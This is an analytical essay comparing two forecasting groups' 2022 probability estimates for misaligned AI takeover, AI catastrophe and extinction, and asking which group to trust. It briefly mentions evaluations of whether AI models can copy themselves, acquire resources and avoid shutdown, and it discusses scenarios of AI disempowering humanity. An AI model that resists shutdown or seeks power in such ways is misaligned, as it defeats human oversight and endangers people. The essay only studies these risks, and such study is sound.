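# Samotsvety and the XPT superforecasters: whose estimates of AI catastrophe to trust

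## What each group forecast, and how far apart the forecasts are

In the autumn of 2022, two groups of accomplished forecasters gave very different estimates of the danger from artificial intelligence. Samotsvety, a small invited group, put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. A takeover means that AI systems with unintended goals disempower humanity, whether or not most people die. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave median estimates of 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.38% for extinction caused by AI. A catastrophe means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Both groups made their forecasts before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

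Forecasters of this kind state probabilities for events, and organisers score them once the outcome is known. A superforecaster is someone whom the Good Judgment Project (a research programme led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock) or its successor company has identified as unusually accurate. Superforecasters earned that label mostly on short-term questions about geopolitics and economics. Nobody has a record on questions that resolve in 2100, so readers have to judge the two groups on other grounds. They first need to know what each group was estimating, because the 25% and 2.13% figures are estimates of different things.

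### Samotsvety

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety as a team on Foretell, a forecasting competition later renamed INFER, which they won in 2020 and 2021. They then invited others with strong records and sensible comments, mostly from the public site Good Judgment Open, with a few from INFER and from Metaculus, another public site. Some strong forecasters joined through social connections instead, and Lifland acknowledges that this tilted the group further toward effective altruism (EA), a movement in which concern about AI risk is common.

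Samotsvety made its AI forecasts in response to two requests. Lifland had written in a book review that almost all of the group gave at least a 5% chance to disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070, and a reader asked for the numbers. The FTX Foundation, a philanthropic funder tied to the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt later in 2022, asked for forecasts on three questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Lifland surveyed the members and got eleven sets of answers, including Lifland's own. The September 2022 post reporting the results gave aggregates and ranges but no reasons, because the forecasters had no time to write them up.

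### The tournament and its scoring

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the XPT from June to the end of October 2022. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that FRI wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's forecasts, and whether accuracy on short-range questions goes with particular views about long-range ones. In a post co-written with FRI, Rose Hadshar counts 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Her table of AI forecasts, however, lists 88 superforecasters. The experts came from several fields, and about 30 of them were the domain experts on AI.

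Participants first forecast alone. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) then placed superforecasters and experts in separate online teams. Over four stages, participants revised their forecasts, wrote up their reasons and argued with people from the other group. They debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on the work, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts to estimate biological risks. One participant, commenting on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, remembered the team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, with replies that often took more than a week. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

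Forecasters in 2022 could not be rewarded for accuracy about 2100, because the outcomes were not yet known. For questions that reach beyond 2030, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why this might draw out honest judgments. If everyone expects the others to research a question and report their best guesses, each forecaster's own best guess is also the best prediction of what the others will say.

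In their example, three forecasters win a prize only if they all name the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They can say 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers is stable once all three choose it, because anyone who switches loses the prize. But if the others know that one of the three will always do the modelling, and all three expect careful work to lead to the same answer, only 500 million is stable.

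Reciprocal scoring has known weaknesses. It rewards a forecaster for departing from an honest view if the others seem biased or lack information that the forecaster has. Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters with good records should expect little bias from one another, and that few facts stay private in large teams. In their experiment, which could only use questions whose outcomes became known, people under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people scored on actual outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive.

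For each long-range question, XPT participants gave their own probability and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The reciprocal score depended on these predictions. The headline medians come from the participants' own probabilities, so the scoring incentive affected them only indirectly.

### The 2022 numbers

The table lists each group's forecasts. Samotsvety's ranges run from the lowest to the highest individual answer, and the superforecasters' figures are all medians.

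| Question | Samotsvety (n=11) | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe | 25% (range 3–91.5%) | not asked |
| AI catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dies within five years) | not asked | 0.01% by 2030; 0.73% by 2050; 2.13% by 2100 |
| AI extinction (population below 5,000) | not asked | 0.0001% by 2030; 0.03% by 2050; 0.38% by 2100 |
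| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% (range 4–98%) | not asked |
| Human extinction, given AGI by 2070 | not asked | 1% by 2100; 3% by 2200 |
| Arrival of AGI | 32% within 20 years (range 10–70%); 73% by 2100 (range 45–80%) | 13% by 2070 |

The AI domain experts' forecasts fell between those of the two groups, with medians of 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction by 2100. Samotsvety's estimate drops from 25% to 14% without the members who were highly engaged in EA before joining.

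The groups also combined their individual answers differently. Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answer to each question and took the geometric mean of the odds for the remaining nine. A probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), and the geometric mean, *g*, is the *n*th root of the product of *n* odds. The combined probability is *g*/(1 + *g*). For instance, forecasts of 5%, 20% and 60% have odds of 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5. The geometric mean of these odds is 0.27, which converts back to 21%. The ordinary average of the three forecasts is 28%, and the median is 20%.

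FRI used the median, which doesn't depend on how far outlying answers are from the middle. This matters a lot when forecasts are as skewed as they were in the XPT. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million, while first-stage answers ranged from 0 to 21.9%. The high answers would have pulled up an ordinary average. Samotsvety's method would have had the opposite problem, because a single zero left after trimming makes the whole aggregate zero.

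Even so, aggregation cannot explain the gap between the two headline figures. The lowest of Samotsvety's eleven forecasts for takeover was 3%, which is above the superforecasters' median of 2.13% for catastrophe, so no method of averaging the eleven could produce a figure as low as that median. The member who answered 91.5% doesn't explain the group's high figure either, because Lifland's trimming removed that answer.

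### Takeover, catastrophe and extinction

Dividing 25% by 2.13% gives a ratio of about 12, and dividing it by 0.38% gives about 66. Both ratios compare different events.

AI systems could take control of governments and resources without killing a tenth of humanity. They might gain influence through trade or an alliance with a powerful state, and never have a reason to kill on that scale. Samotsvety's question covers that outcome, but FRI's catastrophe question does not. Hadshar records that the XPT teams discussed nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and attacks on supply chains as ways for AI to cause mass death. A war that AI helped to start could kill a tenth of humanity and still leave humans in charge, which would count as an AI catastrophe but not as a takeover. So neither figure is an upper bound on the other. Nobody asked the superforecasters for a probability of takeover, and theirs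 could in principle have been much higher than 2.13%.

Extinction is a far narrower outcome than humans losing control of their future. Several XPT teams argued that killing everyone would be logistically very hard, and that AI systems would have little reason to hunt down the millions of people in remote places. These are good reasons to forecast a low probability of extinction, but they have almost no bearing on whether humans would keep control.

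Samotsvety's 25% is also conditional, because Lifland asked for the chance of takeover "barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe". APS, a term from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes AI that has advanced capabilities, can plan and has strategic awareness. The 25% therefore leaves out futures in which some disaster strikes before such AI exists, but this makes little difference. The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at about 9%. Even if every such catastrophe came before APS AI and ruled out a later takeover, 25% would drop only to about 23%.

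The choice of outcome makes a much larger difference, but the best available evidence of its size is one person's opinion. A later FRI study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant that, for at least a million years, either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expected from AI takeover would meet this definition, because they expected the economy to grow enormously under AI control and expected whoever held power to keep some humans alive.

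FRI's staff replied that the advisers most worried about AI had thought the definition broad enough. As a further check, they pointed to a question in the study about the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median participant among those concerned about AI said 32%, and the median sceptic said 1%. Many people who take AI risk seriously evidently expect a takeover to be deadly. One quarter is a reasonable figure, but only as an illustration.

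### Risk if AGI arrives by 2070

Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain another part of the gap. Someone who doubts that AGI will exist this century will give a low probability to AI catastrophe, however dangerous they think AGI would be. Samotsvety gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years, while the superforecasters gave it 13% by 2070. But these forecasts depend heavily on how AGI is defined, so a fair comparison has to use the same definition as well as the same date. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, reports in its review of forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, that 33 XPT superforecasters gave a median of 25% by 2048 under Metaculus's definition.

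Both groups answered a question that does this. In late September 2022, shortly after Samotsvety published its forecasts, the FTX Foundation's grant-making arm, the Future Fund, offered large prizes to anyone who could change its estimates of AI risk. It counted as AGI any AI that transforms the world as profoundly as systems able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less would. It estimated a 15% chance that, given AGI by 2070, humanity would go extinct or "drastically curtail its future potential" through loss of control. Samotsvety had already answered a version of this question at the foundation's request. After the tournament, FRI gave the XPT participants a definition in nearly the same words and asked them to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070.

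Samotsvety put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38%. Among the 78 superforecasters who replied, the median forecast for human extinction was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. Samotsvety's figure is 38 times the first and about 13 times the second. The 2200 forecast is the better comparison because Samotsvety's question had no end date. An AGI built in 2069, for example, would have only three decades to cause extinction by 2100.

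The same 78 superforecasters gave a median of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100 without any assumption about AGI. Samotsvety's 25% is about 111 times that. Assuming AGI by 2070 cuts the ratio to 38, about a third as large. This is a rough comparison because Samotsvety's 38% covers any existential catastrophe that AI causes, while the 25% covers only misaligned takeover. Still, it suggests that timelines explain a modest share of the disagreement, and that most of it comes from what each group expects after AGI arrives and from the difference between existential catastrophe and extinction.

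The commenter's one quarter gives a sense of how much that last difference might matter. A quarter of 38% is 9.5%, which is between nine and ten times the superforecasters' figure for 2100 and about three times their figure for 2200. Samotsvety's least worried member said 4%, and a quarter of that is 1%, the same as the superforecasters' median for 2100.

The threefold gap is much smaller than the headline ratios of twelve and sixty-six, but it depends heavily on the adjustment. If every existential catastrophe from AI ended in extinction by 2200, the gap would stay at thirteenfold. It would disappear if only about 8% of them did, since 8% of 38% is 3%. The true share could well be below a quarter, because FRI's later definition counted collapse as well as extinction, while the survey question mentioned only extinction. The participants who expected mass death would put the share higher.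 A gap of three to thirteen times is therefore the most defensible reading on the longer horizon, with the lower end plausible for anyone who thinks most takeovers would leave many people alive.

FRI asked the survey questions once, after the tournament had closed, so the answers never went through the four stages of argument. The questions were about human extinction and didn't name AI as the cause, so the 3% may include some risk from other causes. The medians of 1% and 3% also look rounded. Rounding a median of 0.6% up to 1% would lower the ratio from about 63 to 38, so these ratios are not precise to two digits.

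### Shared members

Both groups include superforecasters. Samotsvety has listed sixteen members on its website, and eight of them are Good Judgment superforecasters. Four of those eight, Tolga Bilge, Juan Cambeiro, Jared Leibowich and Jonathan Mann, were among the eleven people who produced Samotsvety's 2022 forecasts. Another of the eleven, Molly Hickman, also worked as a data analyst at FRI, did part of the analysis of the XPT's AI forecasts, and co-wrote the 2025 paper on the tournament with Karger and colleagues.

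## Why the two groups disagree: selection, engagement, incentives and knowledge of AI

The four superforecasters who forecast with Samotsvety all put the chance of takeover at 3% or more, so being a superforecaster does not by itself lead people to the XPT's low numbers. Critics and participants have suggested other causes. Each group may have attracted people who already leaned toward its view, or the XPT superforecasters may never have engaged properly with the case for concern. The two exercises also rewarded different things, and Samotsvety's members may have known more about AI.

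### Who joined each group

If selection explains the gap, Samotsvety's members from outside EA should give estimates close to those of the XPT superforecasters. Five such members, most of whom had little contact with EA before joining, produced the group's lower figure of 14% for takeover. They put the chance of existential catastrophe given AGI by 2070 at 23%, compared with 38% for the whole group.

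The five gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2100, slightly more than the whole group's 73%, so doubts about its arrival don't explain these lower figures. Within Samotsvety, then, a background in EA is associated more with expecting AGI to be dangerous than with expecting it to arrive this century.

Using 14% instead of 25% cuts the ratio to the superforecasters' 2.13% from about twelve to just under seven. The evidence for this reduction is weak, because the 14% combines only three forecasts after Lifland's trimming. The five forecasters had also joined a group that discussed AI risk together, and splitting the group by earlier EA engagement cannot reveal views that members picked up from one another afterwards.

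Selection affected the XPT too. About 42% of its experts had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. People who worry about AI are more likely to study it and to volunteer for a tournament about it, which probably raised the experts' median. The effect on the superforecasters is harder to guess. Someone who considers these risks negligible has little reason to spend dozens of hours on them, so the superforecasters who took part may have been more worried than those who stayed away. In that case, a representative sample of superforecasters would have given lower estimates, even further from Samotsvety's.

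Selection also affects which arguments people hear. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) quotes a sceptic who thought that people concerned about AI spend too much time in like-minded circles and find catastrophic futures much easier to imagine than benign ones. If a community mainly develops arguments that AI is dangerous, its members will hear a one-sided set, even if each argument is sound. This could also have influenced Samotsvety's non-EA members, since they read much of the same material. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

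### Whether the XPT participants engaged with the arguments

Several participants were unimpressed with the XPT's debates. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, thought the effort was spread too thinly over 59 questions. The organisers asked participants to focus on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to cover more. McCluskey wanted to argue about a few central issues, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as another round of hype, and McCluskey could not get them to look more closely. The main exception was someone who found it deeply mysterious how an AI could understand cause and effect, but softened after McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causal reasoning.

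Others described careless answers. One participant saw forecasters give an event a higher chance by 2030 than by 2050. Another forecaster, asked how many humans would ever live in the future, gave a number below 100. Answers like these would shift a median only if most of them erred in the same direction. The thin debate is a more serious problem, because many superforecasters may have kept a first impression that nobody had properly challenged.

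FRI tested this possibility in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of this second group.

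The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's position. Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group.

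The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median for existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of that movement came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, which the study did not count as existential catastrophe.

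The two sides could nonetheless describe each other's arguments well. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, the lists mostly matched. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics had left out the argument that survival requires many things to go right.

One concerned participant observed that sceptics list the steps that must all happen for humanity to die out, and multiply their probabilities. With four steps at a 30% chance each, the risk is under 1%. Concerned people list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. With four of those at an 80% chance each, the risk is 59%. Both calculations are valid, and the estimate depends on which outcome a forecaster treats as the default.

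FRI calls the study's findings "moderate" evidence against the idea that poor engagement explains the gap in the summary, but "strong" evidence in the conclusion. "Moderate" is fairer, because FRI chose sceptics who had kept a low estimate through the XPT's months of argument, which excluded any superforecasters who had been persuaded. Karger, FRI's research director, defends the stronger reading in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Karger is right that there is no evidence that 1,000 hours of work would have brought agreement, but nobody has tried it.

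### What might change their minds

The participants and FRI's staff suggested about 250 questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, might shift people's views of the longer-term risk. The most promising was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar organisation would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

The report applies this question to a typical pair, a sceptic whose estimate is 0.20% and a concerned participant whose estimate is 22.9%. If the tests found these abilities, the sceptic's estimate would rise only to 0.22% and the concerned participant's to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 percentage points. If they didn't, the concerned participant's estimate would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Combining the pair's own forecasts gives a 22% chance that the tests find the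 abilities. On the report's measure, the expected gap falls from 22.7 points to 21.48, so the best question available would remove only about one point of disagreement.

Most of that expected convergence comes from the concerned group being reassured. An alarming result would raise the sceptics' median forecast tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave such a result only a 1% chance. People may also be poor at predicting how they would react. Another question asked forecasters to suppose there had been two separate events in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. The concerned group's median forecast of existential catastrophe in that case was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% after about an hour on a fuller version of the question.

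The groups were closer on what AI will do eventually. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human wellbeing. The sceptics gave these a 30% chance over the next thousand years, and the concerned group 40%.

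They differed far more about timing. For the same set of outcomes before 2100, the sceptics' median was 7.6% and the concerned group's was 35%. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics thought that many important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

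These thousand-year forecasts express little more than attitude, since nobody has shown any skill at that range. The forecasts for 2100 are more useful. The groups differed by less than a factor of five on the broad set of outcomes, but by more than a factor of 150 on existential catastrophe. A superforecaster can therefore give extinction a tiny probability and still worry considerably about AI. Several sceptics said this, and one called a 1% risk high.

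The two groups also trusted different people's judgement. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would halve their estimates of the risk. If that happened, the concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about the researchers said it would not affect their forecast.

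### What the forecasters were rewarded for

XPT participants could earn money by predicting one another's forecasts, whereas Samotsvety's members answered an unscored survey. If these incentives explain the gap, the XPT forecasts should show signs of conformity. But the XPT score did not depend on participants' own probabilities, so they were free to disagree with the group, and at least one did, giving a 22% chance of extinction from AI.

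The best reciprocal scorers don't look like conformists either. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the 0.38% median for all superforecasters. If they had just been echoing the group, their estimates would have been closer to its median. But being good at predicting other forecasters' answers does not show that they were right about AI.

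Scoring people on what happens would create a different problem. Suppose a forecaster believes that extinction has probability *p* and reports *q*. Under the Brier score, a common scoring rule, the penalty is *q*² if humanity survives and (1 − *q*)² if it doesn't. The expected penalty is (1 − *p*)*q*² + *p*(1 − *q*)², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. But nobody can be penalized after extinction, so only (1 − *p*)*q*² remains, and that is lowest when *q* is zero, whatever the forecaster believes.

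This flaw affects any extinction question that organisers score on the outcome. It cannot explain the gap here, because reciprocal scoring doesn't depend on the outcome and Samotsvety's survey had no penalties.

Participants may also have anchored on numbers they had just read. The XPT's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were 5%. Wording and examples can greatly change people's answers to questions like these. When FRI surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in one version of the question and one in 15 million in another.

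Anchoring might help to explain why the domain experts' median for extinction was 3%. It cannot explain why the superforecasters gave such low estimates, since a list dominated by estimates of 5% should have pulled them up. The participant who said 22% suspected that others treated the highest published estimates, around 10%, as a ceiling. Samotsvety's members had read a similar estimate in Carlsmith's original report, which put the risk at 5% by 2070, but their own estimates were still far higher.

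### Whether studying the same report closes the gap

Samotsvety's members had studied the case for AI risk more closely than most forecasters. Most had read Carlsmith's report, and those short of time had skimmed it or watched a presentation. They discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. About five had some expertise in AI. Lifland had expected a lot of scepticism and was surprised by how seriously they took the risk. If this knowledge explains their higher estimates, superforecasters who study the same report should reach similar ones.

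Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, ran something close to this test. The Future Fund had started the project in 2022, before FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, funded the review with a $231,000 contract. The reviewers included superforecasters with and without AI expertise. They first worked alone, then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge one another and more superforecasters added their judgments. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

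Carlsmith's argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's original report | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI with advanced capabilities, planning and strategic awareness | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
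| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows into the disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| Disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters accepted more of Carlsmith's argument than one would guess from their final estimate. They gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, against Carlsmith's 21%, so they thought it twice as likely that people would have strong reasons to build powerful AI that is hard to align. They were far more sceptical about what would follow, giving the last three premises a combined probability of 0.5%, a fiftieth of Carlsmith's 25%. Like the sceptics in FRI's study, they doubted that failures would grow until humans lost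 control. Part of the difference is also about values, since Carlsmith regards the last premise, on whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, as largely a matter of ethics.

A long chain of premises may push estimates down. Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives about 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland argues that the report should ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how humanity might avoid catastrophe. He thinks the report's framing may bias readers towards low estimates. But Samotsvety's members read the same report and did not give low estimates, so the framing cannot explain the whole difference.

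Good Judgment also asked for the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 6%. This is the closest match to Samotsvety's 38%, because both estimates cover existential catastrophe and assume AGI by 2070. Samotsvety's figure is about six times as high, which is within the range of three to thirteen times that the XPT survey suggested. The five Samotsvety members without a strong EA background said 23%, just under four times the superforecasters' median.

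The two estimates are still not fully comparable. Samotsvety's question had no end date and included catastrophes that people might cause by misusing AI, both of which would raise its estimate. Samotsvety also answered before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, while the superforecasters gave their final answers afterward. Even so, the comparison suggests that the groups' estimates differ severalfold even when both have read the same report, and that a difference in EA background could account for a noticeable part of the gap.

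Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters after the review, because he did not find their written arguments very persuasive. He also suspected that much of the disagreement was about how much weight to give each consideration, which is hard to settle by argument. Successful forecasters may have their greatest advantage in that kind of judgment, though their record on long-range questions is much less proven.

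## Which group has been more accurate

Superforecasters and Samotsvety both had track records by 2022. Since then, some of the XPT's shorter-range AI questions have resolved, and both groups have published newer forecasts.

### Records up to 2022

The strongest evidence for Samotsvety's accuracy comes from INFER, which ranked forecasters by relative Brier score. This score compares a forecaster's accuracy with other people's on the same questions. Lower is better, and a negative score means the forecaster beat the others. In 2021, according to Samotsvety's record page, Samotsvety scored -3.259, the next-best team scored -0.889, and a group that INFER called "Pro Forecasters" scored -0.267. Samotsvety also won in 2020, when it scored -0.912 and the runner-up scored -0.062.

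Brier scores never go above 2, so Samotsvety's -3.259 must be a total over several questions. A team can improve its total by answering more questions well, so the gap doesn't mean Samotsvety was almost four times as accurate as its nearest rival. Also, only three of the eleven people who made the 2022 AI forecasts were on the INFER team.

Twelve members, including those three, list scores from Good Judgment Open. Their Brier scores range from 63% to 82% of the median forecaster's. Samotsvety recruited people partly because of such scores, so some of that lead was probably luck. The Good Judgment Project also chose its superforecasters by score, taking the top 2% of participants each year. But its researchers then followed them and found that they stayed accurate, which is better evidence of skill than the scores used to select them.

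Lifland believes Samotsvety is more accurate than superforecasters in general, and gives two examples of superforecasters' errors. Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they put the chance of no invasion at 84%, while Lifland put it at 55%. During the Delta wave of Covid-19, they gave a 14% chance that the seven-day median of new US cases would pass 140,000. The median peaked at about 150,000. Lifland had publicly disagreed with both forecasts in advance.

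A commenter replied that anyone who looks for mistakes by an elite group will find some, and that a fair test would use questions chosen beforehand. Lifland agreed that such a test would be better. Events that forecasters consider 14% or 16% likely should happen about one time in seven, and Lifland had seen many more than two of the superforecasters' public forecasts, so he could have found two such misses even if the forecasters were well calibrated. Samotsvety has also had misses, and a post-mortem on its site describes one. A member gave an 81% chance that the US Supreme Court would overturn a North Carolina ruling in *Moore v. Harper*, but the court upheld it.

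Superforecasters' reputation also rests on a widely repeated claim that they beat US intelligence analysts by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Misha Yagudin and colleagues, 2022) traces the figure to a study that combined the two groups' forecasts by different methods. The Good Judgment Project weighted its forecasters by past accuracy, expertise and psychological profile, then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. The analysts' forecast was the price in an internal prediction market with little trading. The project's forecasters and the analysts did about equally well when both groups' forecasts came from prediction markets.

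The project's winning method also drew on ordinary forecasters, and no version of it used superforecasters alone. Good Judgment acknowledges in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. Yagudin co-founded Samotsvety and so has a stake in the question, but Good Judgment has conceded the main facts.

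Yagudin and colleagues found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. This weakens the case for automatically preferring the XPT superforecasters' estimate of the risk of AI extinction (0.38%) to the domain experts' estimate (3%). It also gives little reason to trust Samotsvety more, since most of its members are generalists too.

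### Predicting other forecasters

The XPT's reciprocal scores gave one measure of skill before any of its questions resolved. Among both superforecasters and experts, people with higher scores tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. The top fifth of AI experts by score gave a median of 3% for AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all AI experts.

If reciprocal scores reflect good judgment, this pattern favours the low estimates. Superforecasters scored higher than experts overall, but FRI cautions that they did so by predicting other superforecasters more accurately. The two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have discussed forecasts together for years, so they may simply know how their colleagues think.

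That familiarity cannot explain why the best-scoring experts also gave lower estimates. But part of the score came from predicting the superforecasters' estimates, which were low, and experts who shared their outlook may have found that easier. There is some evidence that people with better reciprocal scores are also more accurate on short-range questions, but none yet for questions about 2100.

### How the XPT's short-range forecasts turned out

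In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of 38 of the 172 XPT questions, those whose outcomes were known by then. These questions covered AI progress, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

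Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on both. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians did not clearly beat extending the trend.

Both groups expected much less AI progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

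| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the superforecasters' probability. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in language models caused all four, so someone who underestimated it would have missed them all. The evidence is therefore closer to a single surprise, which favours the experts by perhaps three or four to one.

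Superforecasters came closer on climate technology, where progress was slower than either group expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Superforecasters may therefore generally expect technology to change slowly, which helped them on climate and hurt them on AI.

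In the same study, FRI compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so people who forecast well over three years were about as worried about the long term as people who forecast badly. The study therefore gives little support for concluding from the superforecasters' AI misses that they also underestimate the danger. It also removes a reason for trusting their low estimates.

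FRI measured accuracy over all 38 questions, only some of which concerned AI, so this test could have missed a link between predicting AI progress accurately and worrying about AI.

Even a strong link would mainly be evidence about when AGI arrives, and disagreement about timelines explains only a modest share of the gap between the superforecasters' estimates and Samotsvety's. A superforecaster could admit being badly wrong about the speed of AI progress and still think extinction is unlikely.

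The study covered only XPT participants, so its results can't be used to rank Samotsvety. The experts' better results on AI are at most indirect support for Samotsvety, which, like the experts, expected faster progress than the superforecasters did.

### What superforecasters expect now

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. The median superforecaster gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, even odds of arriving by 2047. This implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. In September 2022, Samotsvety had put the chance of AGI by 2042 at 32%.

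The XPT superforecasters had given AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. Part of this large difference could come from differences in the questions and panels. LEAP's definition requires a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists. Samotsvety's 2022 definition was based on economic transformation and did not require a vote. LEAP is also a new panel, so its superforecasters may differ in outlook from the XPT's.

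LEAP itself provides firmer evidence of people changing their minds. In both mid-2025 and spring 2026, panellists rated the impact they expected from AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale. A 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and an 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters now also expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts, whose median year is 2050.

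The AGI questions remain unresolved, so none of this proves that Samotsvety was right. But forecasters who use evidence well should not revise their estimates predictably in one direction. If superforecasters as a whole have moved as far towards the view Samotsvety published in 2022 as these surveys suggest, Samotsvety probably read the early evidence about AI progress better.

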